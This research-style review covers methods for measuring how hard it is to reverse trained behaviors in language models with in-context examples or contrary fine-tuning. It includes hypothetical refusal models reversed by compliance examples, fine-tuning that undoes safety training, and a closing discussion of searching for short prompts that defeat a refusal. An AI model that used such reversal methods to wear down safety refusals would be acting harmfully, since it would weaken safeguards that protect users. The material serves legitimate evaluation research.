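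Huang and Zhang found that the model's uncertainty also mattered. They asked each model about every story 21 times before the test. A fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where the model's answers had been fairly evenly divided than on stories where all 21 had agreed. This is roughly what would happen if disagreement shifted the log odds by the same amount in every case, since the same shift changes a probability much more near 50% than near zero. The result would then depend on both the strength of the belief and the tendency to defer.

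A single comparison belief may not separate the strength of a belief from the model's deference, because deference varies with the subject and the kind of challenge. GPT-4o held out much longer than Gemma 2 9B in Hong and colleagues' debates but gave way sooner on stereotypes, and Huang and Zhang's rankings changed with the kind of message. The comparison beliefs need to be similar in subject to the belief being measured, and the user has to challenge them in the same way. Fine-tuning on a new belief could also make a model more or less deferential in general, so an experimenter should test the comparison beliefs before and after training.

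## When added text weakens a behavior whatever it says

Adding counter-evidence also makes a prompt longer and changes its format, and those changes alone may weaken a behavior. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found a trained habit that became weaker no matter what text they put before the question, even when the text was examples of the habit itself.

### A habit tied to bare questions

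The model with this habit is Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1. Its developer, the research institute Ai2, released all of its post-training data. One dataset contains about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of them ask about inventions that never happened, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and teach the model to reply that Watt did not invent it. Tülu 3 learned this too broadly. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it wrongly replied that he did not invent it.

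Murray and colleagues confirmed the source by training new models on different mixtures. Removing some of the 250 rejections, or adding true invention questions with correct answers, made the models reject fewer true facts. All the models still rejected more than 90% of the false ones.

The researchers then placed example exchanges before the test question and measured how often Tülu 3 rejected a true fact. Some prompts contained rejections like those in the training data, some contained correct answers about real inventions, and others contained unrelated exchanges. The model rejected true facts significantly less often with every kind of context than with no context, and longer prompts generally lowered the rate further. Correct answers lowered it more than rejections did, so the content also mattered. But the model still rejected true facts less often after ten example rejections than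 after one correct answer.

Even examples of rejection weakened the habit. Murray and colleagues suggest this is because Tülu 3 had learned it only for invention questions that begin a conversation. When other exchanges come first, the prompt may look more like the longer conversations elsewhere in the training data, which trained the model to answer differently.

They present this explanation as likely but didn't test it. One test would be to put ordinary conversation before some of the 250 training questions and see whether the habit then persists when text is added. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) ran a similar test on a different behavior. Models write shorter reasoning when a prompt contains irrelevant text. After fine-tuning on examples padded with up to 16,000 tokens of such text, a model kept its reasoning near the normal length even with 32,000 tokens of it. Accuracy still fell somewhat,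 so unfamiliar prompts may not be the whole explanation.

If the explanation is right, the habit may be strong but narrow. Correct answers would make rejections fall quickly, but unrelated conversation would weaken the habit too. An experimenter who tried only correct answers would miss this and might conclude that training had barely instilled the habit.

Some habits are even narrower and depend on the exact wording of a question. Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 2+5=7?" and it answered "no" in all 20 trials. It also always answered "no" to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Replacing "correct" with "true" eliminated the wrong answer, which is the most any demonstration could have done.

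The same problem affects experiments with instructions. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts to the tests of Claude models made the unwanted behaviors much rarer. These prompts are long and describe how Claude should behave, so either their length or their instructions could be responsible.

### Words that become likelier because they are in the prompt

Added text can also change answers through repetition. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that a model gives a higher score to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one, and called this contextual entrainment. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same for whole sentences in 26 models.

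Liu and Chu also measured the effect on accuracy by asking six models factual questions, such as "Which country is Tokyo in?", after a single sentence of context. With no context, the models answered 74.1% of the questions correctly on average. Accuracy fell to 55.9% after a true statement about something else, such as "Paris is part of France," and to 46.5% after a false statement about the item in the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France." The true statement gives no reason to doubt that Tokyo is in Japan, but it puts a wrong answer, France, in the prompt.

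Opinions also changed when Liu and Chu showed the models an opinion on another topic before a survey question, for example a statement about immigrants as neighbors before a question about the importance of family. Models that had originally given a negative opinion kept it only 54.9% of the time after a positive statement and 63.6% of the time after a negative one. The researchers classified opinions automatically by their similarity to two reference statements, which probably adds some error. Even so, a personality questionnaire could show a shift that has little to do with the trait in the examples.

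Repetition seems to depend on a small part of the network. Liu and Chu roughly halved entrainment by switching off 2% to 4% of the attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Accuracy on questions without context fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points. An experimenter with access to a model's weights could repeat a reversal test with those heads switched off to see how much of the threshold depends on repetition.

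### One example in last place

Ming Liu's *In-Context Fixation* (2026) gave small pretrained models eight short descriptions of animals, each labeled "dog" or "cat", and asked them to label another. When all eight labels were "cat", six models labeled descriptions of dogs correctly at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced.

Replacing one of the eight examples with a correctly labeled dog raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when the new example came last, just before the question, but had no effect when it came first. Both prompts contain seven examples of one kind and one of the other, so a dose-response curve that only counts examples would put them at the same point.

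Averaging over random orders gives a fairer estimate but hides the effect of order. Qwen3 8B scored 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label, and 0% with eight "cat" labels. The 42% may mean that the model was uncertain on every prompt, or that it was nearly always right when the "dog" example came late and nearly always wrong when it came early. An experimenter can tell which by reporting the results for each position of the "dog" example.

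Examples can also suppress an answer without giving evidence against it. When Ming Liu replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words, the models put 42% to 67% of the probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". They seemed to treat the labels in the prompt as the only available answers. When all the labels were "cat", the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B still pointed to the right animal almost every time, but later layers overrode it. So a model can still represent its original answer internally even when its output has reversed.

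These were classification tasks for models without instruction tuning, so the effects may be smaller for trained dispositions in chat models. In Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, for example, the gap between uniform and balanced labels shrank to 18 percentage points when the examples appeared in the model's usual chat format. With plain text, the two instruction-tuned models Ming Liu tested had gaps of 52 to 87 points. Changing the punctuation between descriptions and labels made no difference in the Pythia models, so trying only five kinds of punctuation would have suggested that format was irrelevant.

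### What counts as neutral text

Blank space isn't a safe way to control for length. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), adding 30,000 tokens of whitespace reduced performance by up to 17% in a Mistral model and 20% in a Llama model.

Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, compared several fillers in a task where a model had to find a four-digit code in a long prompt. The results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B with about 32,000 tokens were:

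| Text around the code | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence | 96–99% |
| The same fillers, hidden from the model but still taking up positions | 48–54% |
| Statements giving codes for other things, and sometimes a different code for the same thing | 11–21% (across lengths of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens) |

The visible filler did almost no harm. Most of the damage in the last row came from statements that gave a different code for the same item. On a general-knowledge test, the same model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with about 4,000 tokens of whitespace. Yinuo Liu therefore recommends checking any supposed effect of length against visible, neutral text in the same positions.

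Finding a code is different from keeping a trained habit, and unrelated text did weaken Tülu 3's habit. Filler that is harmless for one behavior may disturb another. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) tested four kinds of padding in questions about Korean spelling, and some models did much worse with English padding than with the other three. Using at least two kinds of neutral text would reveal such differences.

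The model's own replies also add to the length of a conversation. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed conversations in which users had revealed a task piece by piece, but replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". This raised the final score by an average of 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply, the score still rose by 0.068. The improvement therefore came from removing what the replies said, not from shortening the conversation. An experimenter who counts turns of disagreement could use the same method to separate the effect of the user's arguments from that of the model's earlier concessions.

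### The control conditions

A threshold study needs several comparisons to rule out these other explanations.

| Condition | What goes before the test question | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No context | Nothing | The starting log odds |
| Neutral text | Unrelated exchanges, with the same number of turns and tokens as the counter-evidence | Weakening caused by length or by having any earlier conversation |
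| Supporting examples | Examples of the trained behavior, with the same length and format | Whether the content matters, and whether the format itself weakens or triggers the behavior |
| Shuffled order | The same contrary examples in many random orders | Dependence on which example comes last |
| Another format | The same contrary examples laid out differently, such as one block of text instead of separate chat turns | Dependence on resemblance to the training data |

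When the test question has a fixed set of answers, such as Yes and No, neutral exchanges that all end in Yes could push the model toward Yes. The exchanges should contain each answer equally often, in random order rather than strict alternation. In Ming Liu's tests, strict alternation lowered the accuracy of Pythia models with at least a billion weights by 72 to 81 percentage points compared with shuffled labels.

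Supporting examples are useful even when the behavior is already near 100%. If they weaken it, as they did in Tülu 3, something other than their content must be the cause. They can also reveal the opposite problem, where the format itself triggers the behavior. Berczi and colleagues suspected this when a few assistant answers strengthened their fine-tuned persona.

### Subtracting the effect of neutral text

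With these controls, an experimenter can estimate how much of a reversal is due to content. At each context dose,

effect of content = log odds with counter-evidence − log odds with neutral text of the same length.

In the invented example below, two models have a habit like Tülu 3's. Both start with log odds of −4 for the correct answer, and each contrary example adds 0.5, so both reach even odds after eight contrary examples. In model A, each neutral exchange adds 0.3 and each supporting example adds 0.1. In model B, neutral exchanges add nothing and each supporting example subtracts 0.5.

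| Exchanges before the question | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after contrary examples, both models | 2% | 12% | 50% | 98% |
| Correct answers after neutral text, model A | 2% | 6% | 17% | 69% |
| Correct answers after supporting examples, model A | 2% | 3% | 4% | 8% |
| Correct answers after neutral text, model B | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The threshold alone does not distinguish the two habits. In model A, the content of each example contributes only 0.2, and any exchange would have contributed the other 0.3. If content had to overcome the starting log odds by itself, model A would need 20 examples and model B would still need eight. Model A's habit is easier to weaken by adding text of any kind, but harder to change by showing the model correct answers. Model A also resembles Tülu 3 in that ten supporting examples (which add 1.0) weaken the habit more than one contrary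 example (which adds 0.5).

The subtraction has to use log odds. In percentages, the difference between contrary and neutral text in model A shrinks from 33 points at eight exchanges to 29 at sixteen, although the effect of content has doubled.

Liu and Chu's results show how much subtracting the control's effect can matter. The table uses percentage points because they don't report log odds for individual questions. The true statement about another item serves as the control for the false one.

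| Model | Accuracy without context | Drop after a false statement | Drop after a true statement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 79.4% | 57.0 | 34.7 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2% | 23.9 | 6.2 | 17.7 |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 67.4% | 29.3 | 13.0 | 16.3 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 80.8% | 16.2 | −0.6 | 16.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, pretrained | 57.0% | 27.7 | 49.4 | −21.7 |
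| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 80.8% | 11.8 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

Based on the false statements alone, instruction tuning appears to make Llama more than twice as resistant to misinformation. Subtracting the effect of the true statements removes most of Llama's advantage and all of Mistral's. Instruction tuning seems mainly to have made these two models less sensitive to an added related sentence, whether true or false. Pretrained Gemma doesn't fit this explanation, because the true statement hurt it more than the false one. The true statement is also an imperfect control because it names a wrong answer to the question, so unrelated text of the same length would be better.

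Subtraction assumes that the effects of length and content add up in log odds, which may be false if a longer prompt also changes how much the model learns from each example. The experimenter could instead keep the length fixed by starting with 32 neutral exchanges and replacing them one at a time, in random positions, with contrary examples. This measures how strong the behavior is in the middle of a conversation. It works only if the behavior is still there after 32 neutral exchanges, and a habit like Tülu 3's might be mostly gone by then.

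## Whether the results can be compared across models and traits

Subtracting the effect of neutral text makes one model's threshold easier to interpret, but it doesn't put different experiments on a common scale. The experiments described so far gave models different kinds of context and recorded different things.

| Experiment | Dose | What the experimenters recorded | Known amount of training? | Correction for the baseline? |
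|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial language | Runs of symbols | Probability of the correct symbol | Yes | Yes, as a separate fitted number |
| Personality questions | Demonstrations | Probability of the answer that fits the trait | No | Yes, as a separate fitted number |
| Fine-tuned Hitler persona | Assistant answers | Share of answers as Hitler, alignment score | Yes, for the fine-tuning | Only for the alignment score |
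| Implanted false facts | Instructions, debate turns, reasoning tokens | Share of answers that fit the false fact | Yes, in documents | No |
| System prompt statements | Statements | Share of answers that fit the trait | No | Yes, through the steerability index |
| User disagreement | Turns | Turn at which the model gives way | No | No |
| Rejection of true facts | Example exchanges | Share of true facts rejected | Yes, about 250 examples | Only a comparison with no context |

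No two rows share both a dose and a measurement. Only the artificial-language experiment combines a known amount of training with a baseline in log odds, and its models were tiny. Even experiments with the same dose and measurement can give thresholds that are hard to compare.

### A higher barrier that reverses sooner

Two hypothetical models both refuse harmful requests. In model A, the log odds of complying start at −6 and rise by 1 with each example of compliance. In model B, they start at −4 and rise by 0.5 per example.

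| Examples | Log odds, A | Compliance, A | Log odds, B | Compliance, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | −4 | 2% |
| 2 | −4 | 2% | −3 | 5% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | −2 | 12% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% | −1 | 27% |
| 8 | +2 | 88% | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | +4 | 98% | +1 | 73% |

A's disposition has the higher barrier, yet A reverses at six examples and B at eight, because A learns twice as fast from examples. B complies more often with two examples, they tie at four, and A complies more often with more than four. A test with a fixed number of examples could therefore rank either model higher, depending on the number chosen.

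The thresholds measure how well each refusal holds up against these examples, but the starting log odds are closer to what most people mean by a refusal's strength. Because the threshold depends on both the starting log odds and the learning rate in context, experimenters should report the two separately. They should also do this when comparing two traits in one model, since examples of one trait may be more informative than examples of the other.

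When compliance without examples is as rare as A's, an experimenter who can't read the model's probabilities directly might measure compliance with more examples and extrapolate back to zero, but the result depends on the assumed curve. A's compliance rates of 12% with four examples and 50% with six imply starting log-odds of −6 if every example adds the same amount, but about −10.9, or a compliance rate of 0.002%, if the total shift grows with the square root of the number of examples.

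### Images that contradict a model's expectations

Real models show the same separation between where they start and how fast they learn. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models that take both images and text. These models often answer based on what they expect instead of what the image shows. For example, a model shown a picture of a peacock with three legs may answer that the peacock has two.

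The researchers assembled 1,160 images for five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its color, naming the shape of a traffic sign, judging which way an object faces, and judging where one object is relative to another. The usual answer was correct for 650 images and wrong for the other 510, which the researchers had altered with an image generator, for example by adding a leg or recoloring a tiger. Two people checked each image without knowing the intended answer.

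Each prompt contained between 0 and 32 examples, each with an image, a question and the correct answer. Ordinary and edited images appeared in equal numbers where possible, so a prompt with 16 examples contained only about eight pieces of counter-evidence.

The main series, Qwen3-VL, includes models from 2 to 235 billion parameters. Sixteen examples raised accuracy on the edited images by 27.2 percentage points in the 235B model and 15.1 points in the 32B model. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 3 points in both. The 4B and 8B models gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the edited images. The larger models were still improving between 16 and 32 examples.

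A control experiment suggests that the small models gained less because they learn less from examples, not because their expectations are stronger. The researchers used simple drawings for which the models had no expected answer, and shuffled the answers among 32 examples so that most were wrong. The 235B model's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 57.5%, while the 2B model's barely changed, from 63.7% to 63.4%. The answers in the examples evidently had little effect on the 2B model, whether they were right or wrong.

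On the color task, in which half of the images were edited, the results of two models crossed, as they do for A and B. Without examples, the 4B model got 86.7% of the colors right and the 32B model got 80.8%. With 16 examples, they got 88.2% and 92.3%. The final gap is smaller than the standard deviation across sets of examples (6.5 points for each model), but the larger model started lower and clearly gained more.

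Wang and colleagues report accuracy and not thresholds, but we can convert some of their figures for edited images to log odds.

| Task and model | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, 16 examples | Gain in points | Starting log odds | Shift in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg counts, Qwen3-VL 32B | 4.2% | 35.8% | 31.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |
| Leg counts, Gemma-4 31B | 21.3% | 70.1% | 48.8 | −1.3 | 2.2 |
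| Colors, Qwen3-VL 32B | 70.0% | 96.7% | 26.7 | +0.8 | 2.5 |
| Directions, Qwen3-VL 32B | 45.9% | 66.9% | 21.0 | −0.2 | 0.9 |

Gemma-4 appears to learn much more than Qwen3-VL from the leg-counting examples when the change is measured in percentage points, but Qwen3-VL learns slightly more when it is measured in log odds. Gemma-4 passes 50% because it starts closer to it. Sixteen examples affect Qwen3-VL's leg counts about as much as its answers about colors, but its color answers were already mostly right without examples, and its leg counts were still mostly wrong with them. The threshold number of examples would therefore be zero for colors and "more than 16" for leg counts, which would hide the fact that the model learns about equally fast in both tasks.

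These conversions are rough because they use averages over images, which can distort log odds, and because two points are too few to determine the shape of a curve. The direction task is also harder to interpret because all its edited images, and none of its ordinary ones, show objects facing up or down, and the model may assign those answers a low probability for any object.

Another test lowered a model's accuracy without examples but had little effect on how much it learned from them. The researchers put a reminder such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" before the question. Across ordinary and edited images, this lowered Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy from 33.0% to 28.9% without examples and from 53.7% to 51.0% with 16. The examples raised the log odds of a correct answer by about 0.9 with or without the reminder.

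### Other reasons for a slow reversal

Examples can also raise accuracy in ways unrelated to overcoming an expectation. In a separate run of the leg-counting task, 16 ordinary examples raised Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy from 32.1% to 54.4%. Sixteen examples of counting plain shapes raised it to 43.5%, about half as much. The added length doesn't explain the gain, since blank images of the same size lowered accuracy. Plain shapes aren't evidence against any belief about animals, so they probably helped by making it clear that the model should count what is in the picture. Two studies could therefore get different thresholds just because they word their questions differently.

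A model may also be unable to do what the examples show. Wang and colleagues tested counting on 450 drawings of 8 to 16 shapes, where the model had no expected answer to overcome. Examples raised accuracy for some numbers but lowered it for others, including 10 and 15. A flat curve on the leg-counting task could therefore come from poor counting or from a strong expectation. For a trained disposition, an experimenter can check whether a version of the model without that training produces the opposite behavior when asked.

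The largest usable dose also varies between models. Qwen3.5 4B improved with four examples but got worse with 16. The researchers suggest that prompt length may be the cause, since 16 or 32 images can take up more than 100,000 tokens. If a model starts to fail before it reaches its threshold, the result is censored, and a larger dose won't reveal the threshold.

One way around these problems is to weaken the expectation directly. Wang and colleagues found the parts of each image that the model had encoded as, say, "peacock", and blocked them while the model answered. Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy on leg counts rose from 32.1% to 46.3% without any examples. Blocking the same number of random parts lowered it to 28.2%. Blocking the encoded parts worked better than 16 examples on colors (95.3% against 92.2%) but worse on leg counts. Like activation steering, this method gives a second measure of the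 barrier, but to use it on a disposition such as refusal, an experimenter would have to find an equivalent of the "peacock" parts.

### Averaging over many contexts

Instead of adding context until the answer reverses, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measured how much a model's answers vary across a large set of contexts. They defined two scores. The persuasion score belongs to a context and measures how far that context moves the model's answers to a question:

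persuasion score of c = sum over answers a of p(a | c, q) · ln[p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)].

Here, q is a question about an entity, such as a person or a country, and p(a | c, q) is the probability of answer a when context c comes before the question. p(a | q) is the probability of that answer averaged over all the contexts. The score is zero if the answer probabilities with the context equal these averages, and it grows as they move away from them. The score is measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

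The susceptibility score is a property of the question about the entity. It is the average persuasion score over all the contexts, which equals the amount by which knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer. A score of zero means that the context makes no difference.

To see how this works, imagine a yes-or-no question and two equally common contexts, one that supports "Yes" and one that supports "No".

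| Entity | Probability of "Yes" after support | Probability of "Yes" after denial | Average | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 85% | 90% | 0.01 |
| Invented | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.37 |

With two possible answers, the score can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, which would require the context to determine the answer completely.

Du and colleagues applied the scores to Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights and public training data. They used 122 kinds of fact, such as a country's official language, with 50 real and 50 invented entities for each. They expected the models to be less susceptible when asked about real entities, because the models had learned something about those in training.

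In the 6.9B model, this difference was statistically significant for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open questions, and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. It generally grew with model size and was absent in the smallest model. Du and colleagues suspect that, for the remaining kinds of fact, the model had learned little about the real entities either.

Because the training data are public, the researchers could also count how often each entity appeared near the correct answer. Entities that did so more often had lower susceptibility, but the correlation was only −0.23, so frequency accounts for about 5% of the variation in susceptibility ranks. The most frequent entities rarely had high scores, while the scores of rare ones ranged from low to high. A high score is therefore some evidence that an entity was rare in training, but a low score is little evidence of how common it was. Counting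 words that appear near each other is also a noisy measure of what a model could have learned, which may have weakened the correlation.

Averaging over contexts avoids having to choose one example or argument to represent the rest. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the score still depends on which contexts are averaged. They used 600 contexts for each kind of fact, and any one entity appeared in only six of them. Contexts that mentioned the entity were more persuasive for nearly every kind of fact, so including more of them would probably have given higher scores and perhaps a different ranking.

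The scores also don't separate the barrier from the learning rate. Model A has a higher barrier than model B, but if half of the contexts contain no examples and half contain eight, A's susceptibility is 0.50 and B's is 0.18. If the longer contexts contain two examples instead of eight, both scores are about 0.003. A therefore looks either almost three times as susceptible as B or about equally susceptible, depending on how many examples the longer contexts contain.

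### Adding a direction to the score

The persuasion score can be as high for a context that makes a model more certain of its original answer as for one that changes that answer. This may partly explain why, in the 6.9B model, only 59% of the kinds of fact with open questions, and 34% with yes-or-no questions, had significantly higher scores for contexts that persuaded the model than for contexts that left its answer unchanged.

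Du also worked on a follow-up that fixes this. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, have the experimenter name a target answer. In the simplest version,

targeted score = probability of the target with the context − probability of the target without it.

The score runs from −1 to 1 and, unlike the earlier score, uses the model's answers without context as the baseline. For reversal experiments, the target would be the opposite of the trained behavior. A second version gives partial credit for getting closer to the target, so if the target is a movie rating of 9, a rating of 7 gets more credit than a rating of 3.

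The score is a difference in probability, so it has the same problem as the steerability index near the ends of the scale. A strong disposition can weaken substantially before the score changes much.

Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B between one and ten reviews of a movie and asked it to rate the movie from 0 to 9. They used negative reviews for movies the model rated highly and positive reviews for movies it rated poorly. With only a few reviews, the negative ones were more persuasive. Adding more negative reviews had almost no further effect, while adding more positive ones had a little, and the difference between the two eventually disappeared. A comparison of the model's resistance to praise and to criticism would therefore give a different result with one review than with ten.

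It also matters whether the experimenter records what a model says or what it does. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) examined AI agents that worked on coding or web research tasks right after a persuasive conversation. It defined susceptibility as how often a change of stated opinion persisted, and compared this with how much the agents' work differed from that of agents given a neutral conversation of the same length. Persuasion was associated with changes in the work, but there was no reliable evidence that the work of more susceptible agents changed more, although the statistical uncertainty leaves room for a modest link. A threshold for changing what a model says it believes may therefore be a poor guide to how much context it takes to change what the model does.

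### Contrary fine-tuning

Further training can also reverse a trained behavior. If the amount of context and the amount of contrary training needed to reverse a behavior both measure the strength of a disposition, they should rank models in the same order. None of the experiments above measured both in the same models, but *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) provides results for training alone.

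The researchers fine-tuned small pretrained models in stages. In one experiment, they trained a model to respond safely to harmful requests, then trained it on unsafe responses to undo this. In others, they used harmful advice followed by good advice, or movie reviews of one sentiment followed by reviews of the opposite sentiment. They varied the length of the first stage to test whether a longer one made the behavior harder to undo.

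The second stage of training quickly returned the models to their original behavior, however long the first had lasted. This held for both good and bad behavior. By this test, one could infer almost nothing about how much training had produced a behavior from the amount of contrary training needed to reverse it.

Berczi and colleagues found the opposite when they used context to reverse a persona. It was much harder to reverse after five passes of training than after two. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the models and behaviors were different and a training step is a coarse unit of measurement. If one step shifts the log odds by 2 and one example in the prompt shifts them by 0.1, barriers of 4 and 6 take 40 and 60 examples to overcome but only two and three steps, and a difference of one step is easy to miss.

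Huang and colleagues taught models to refuse with one fixed sentence, ten stock sentences, natural responses, or responses in ten different styles. Models trained on less varied responses lost their safe behavior faster in the second stage of training, even when that stage used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety.

Their theory predicts this. For a small training step, the change in the probability p of behaving as trained is roughly

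change in p = step size × p(1 − p) × (driving force + rebound force).

The driving force comes from the new training data, and the rebound force is the model's tendency to move away from its current state. (In log odds, the factor p(1 − p) cancels out, so the shift depends only on the step size and the two forces.) In the simplest case,

rebound force = −p · C₁ + (1 − p) · C₂,

where C₁ measures how concentrated the model's trained responses are and C₂ does the same for its other responses. C is 1 if the model always responds in the same way and 0.1 if it chooses equally among ten ways. With p = 0.9 and C₂ = 0.1, a single stock refusal gives a rebound force of −0.89, and ten equally likely ones give −0.08. The researchers can't measure these forces directly in a real language model, so their experiments test only the general pattern.

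### Traces that remain after the behavior reverts

A model that has returned to its original behavior may not be back in its original state. Huang and colleagues took models from the second stage at the point where their behavior matched the original model's, and measured the probability they assigned to the first-stage text. The table shows the average log probability per token for Gemma 2 2B over three training runs. Values closer to zero mean the model assigns the text a higher probability.

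| Steps in the first stage | 0 (original model) | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses | −1.38 | −1.15 | −1.11 | −1.07 | −1.04 |
| Harmful advice | −2.33 | −2.16 | −2.19 | −2.10 | −2.14 |

For the safe responses, the typical probability per token rose from about 25% in the original model to 35% after the longest first stage, although all these models responded safely about equally often. The increase with training was consistent in all three runs for the safe responses, but less regular for the harmful advice.

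The jump between 0 and 128 steps is weaker evidence than it looks because the original model hadn't been through the second stage. That stage used responses to the same kind of request, so it could have made such text more likely by itself. The increase from 128 to 1,024 steps doesn't have this problem, since all those models went through both stages. It is small, about 0.03 for each doubling of first-stage steps, but for the safe responses it does track the amount of earlier training, whereas the models' behavior did not.

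The traces also affected later training. When the researchers repeated the original training in a third stage, the models with a longer first stage relearned the behavior faster, even though all the models began the third stage with matched behavior. This held for safety, harmful advice and movie reviews. Sturgeon and colleagues likewise conclude from their work on personas that interventions with similar effects on behavior can change a model to very different depths. Internal probes of implanted facts also sometimes did not match the models' answers.

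These matched models would be a good test of whether researchers can use context to detect past training. An experimenter could give each model examples of the first-stage behavior and count how many it takes to bring the behavior back. Since the models start with about the same log odds, any difference in the count would have to come from how fast they learn in context. If the models with more first-stage training needed fewer examples, their learning rate in context would reveal a difference in past training that the starting log odds no longer show.

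### The smallest dose depends on the choice of contexts

All of these comparisons assume that the experimenter has settled what counts as a context. A threshold in ordinary examples is the amount that reverses the behavior on average, for examples drawn from a particular collection. The smallest amount that can reverse it may be far lower. Miehling and colleagues cite Bhargava and colleagues (2023), who looked for the most effective prompts and found short ones that greatly change the probability of particular output tokens.

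Allowing more kinds of context can lower the minimum number of tokens but never raise it, and the drop may differ between models. The invented figures below show how many tokens are needed to reverse a refusal in models A and B, assuming an ordinary example has 50 tokens.

| Contexts allowed | Tokens needed, A | Tokens needed, B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples, on average | 300 | 400 |
| The best of 1,000 sets of ordinary examples | 200 | 150 |
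| Any string of tokens, after a long search | 10 | 10 |

B is more resistant to typical examples but less resistant to well-chosen ones, perhaps because a few of the examples affect it very strongly. Once the search covers every possible string, the two models look equally weak, and the number can no longer be used to tell a deeply trained refusal from a shallow one.

Even ordinary examples vary widely in their effect. Across the ten sets of 16 examples that Wang and colleagues used for leg counting, Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy on ordinary and edited images averaged 53.7%, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points. Some of that spread is random variation in the model's answers, but an experimenter who used only one set could easily have measured an accuracy above or below 50%.

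The right set of contexts depends on the purpose. To estimate what a determined attacker could do, an experimenter would search for the shortest prompt that reverses the disposition and report how many prompts were tried, since trying more prompts tends to turn up a shorter one. To compare how two models respond to ordinary counter-evidence, the experimenter would draw many sets of examples from the same collection for both models and report the average threshold and the spread.
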